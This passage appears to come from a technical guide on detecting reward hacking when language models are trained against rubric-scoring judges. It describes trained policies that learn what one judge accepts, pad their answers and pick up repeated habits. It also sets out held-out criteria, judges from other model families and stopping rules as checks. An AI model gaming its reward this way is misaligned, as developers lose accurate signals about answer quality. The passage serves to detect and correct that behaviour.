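A second signal is the score on criteria that training never uses, preferably written by a different author. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the physician criteria this way, and its judge agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Most of the damage came in the first 50 steps, but the runs saved the policy only every 50 steps. Developers should check more often at the start, perhaps every 10 steps, or they may miss the best version.

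Judges that don't see the rubric provide another check, but a single overall preference can hide padding. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. When it assessed repetition and unhelpful material separately, at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. The judge preferred the more complete answers despite their extra length. Asking about padding separately lets the developer see this tradeoff and decide whether readers would accept it.

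Scoring the same answers with a judge from a different model family also helps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical policy gained 17.7 points of rubric coverage when scored by a judge related to the one that supplied the training rewards, but 5.5 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of physician criteria that the related judge passed and DeepSeek failed rose from 27.5% for the untrained model's answers to about 45% for the trained policy's. This widening gap suggests that the policy is learning what one judge accepts.

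Finally, a program can count habits that repeat across several hundred answers, such as the most common first word or closing sentence. A judge that reads one answer at a time cannot detect that 60% of them begin with "Okay". The same counts on the policy's reasoning may reveal habits that do not appear in the answers.

A developer should choose the stopping rule before training starts. One reasonable rule is to stop when the held-out score has fallen at two checks in a row, by more than it varies between repeated measurements, while the training reward is still rising. The developer then goes back to the best saved version, finds out what changed in the answers, adds or rewords a criterion, and resumes training from that version. Continuing from the latest version is riskier because a habit may already appear in every answer, and a penalty can't remove it then.

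Developers can use half of the held-out prompts to choose the best version and the other half to measure the result they report, so that choosing a version that scored well by chance doesn't inflate that result.
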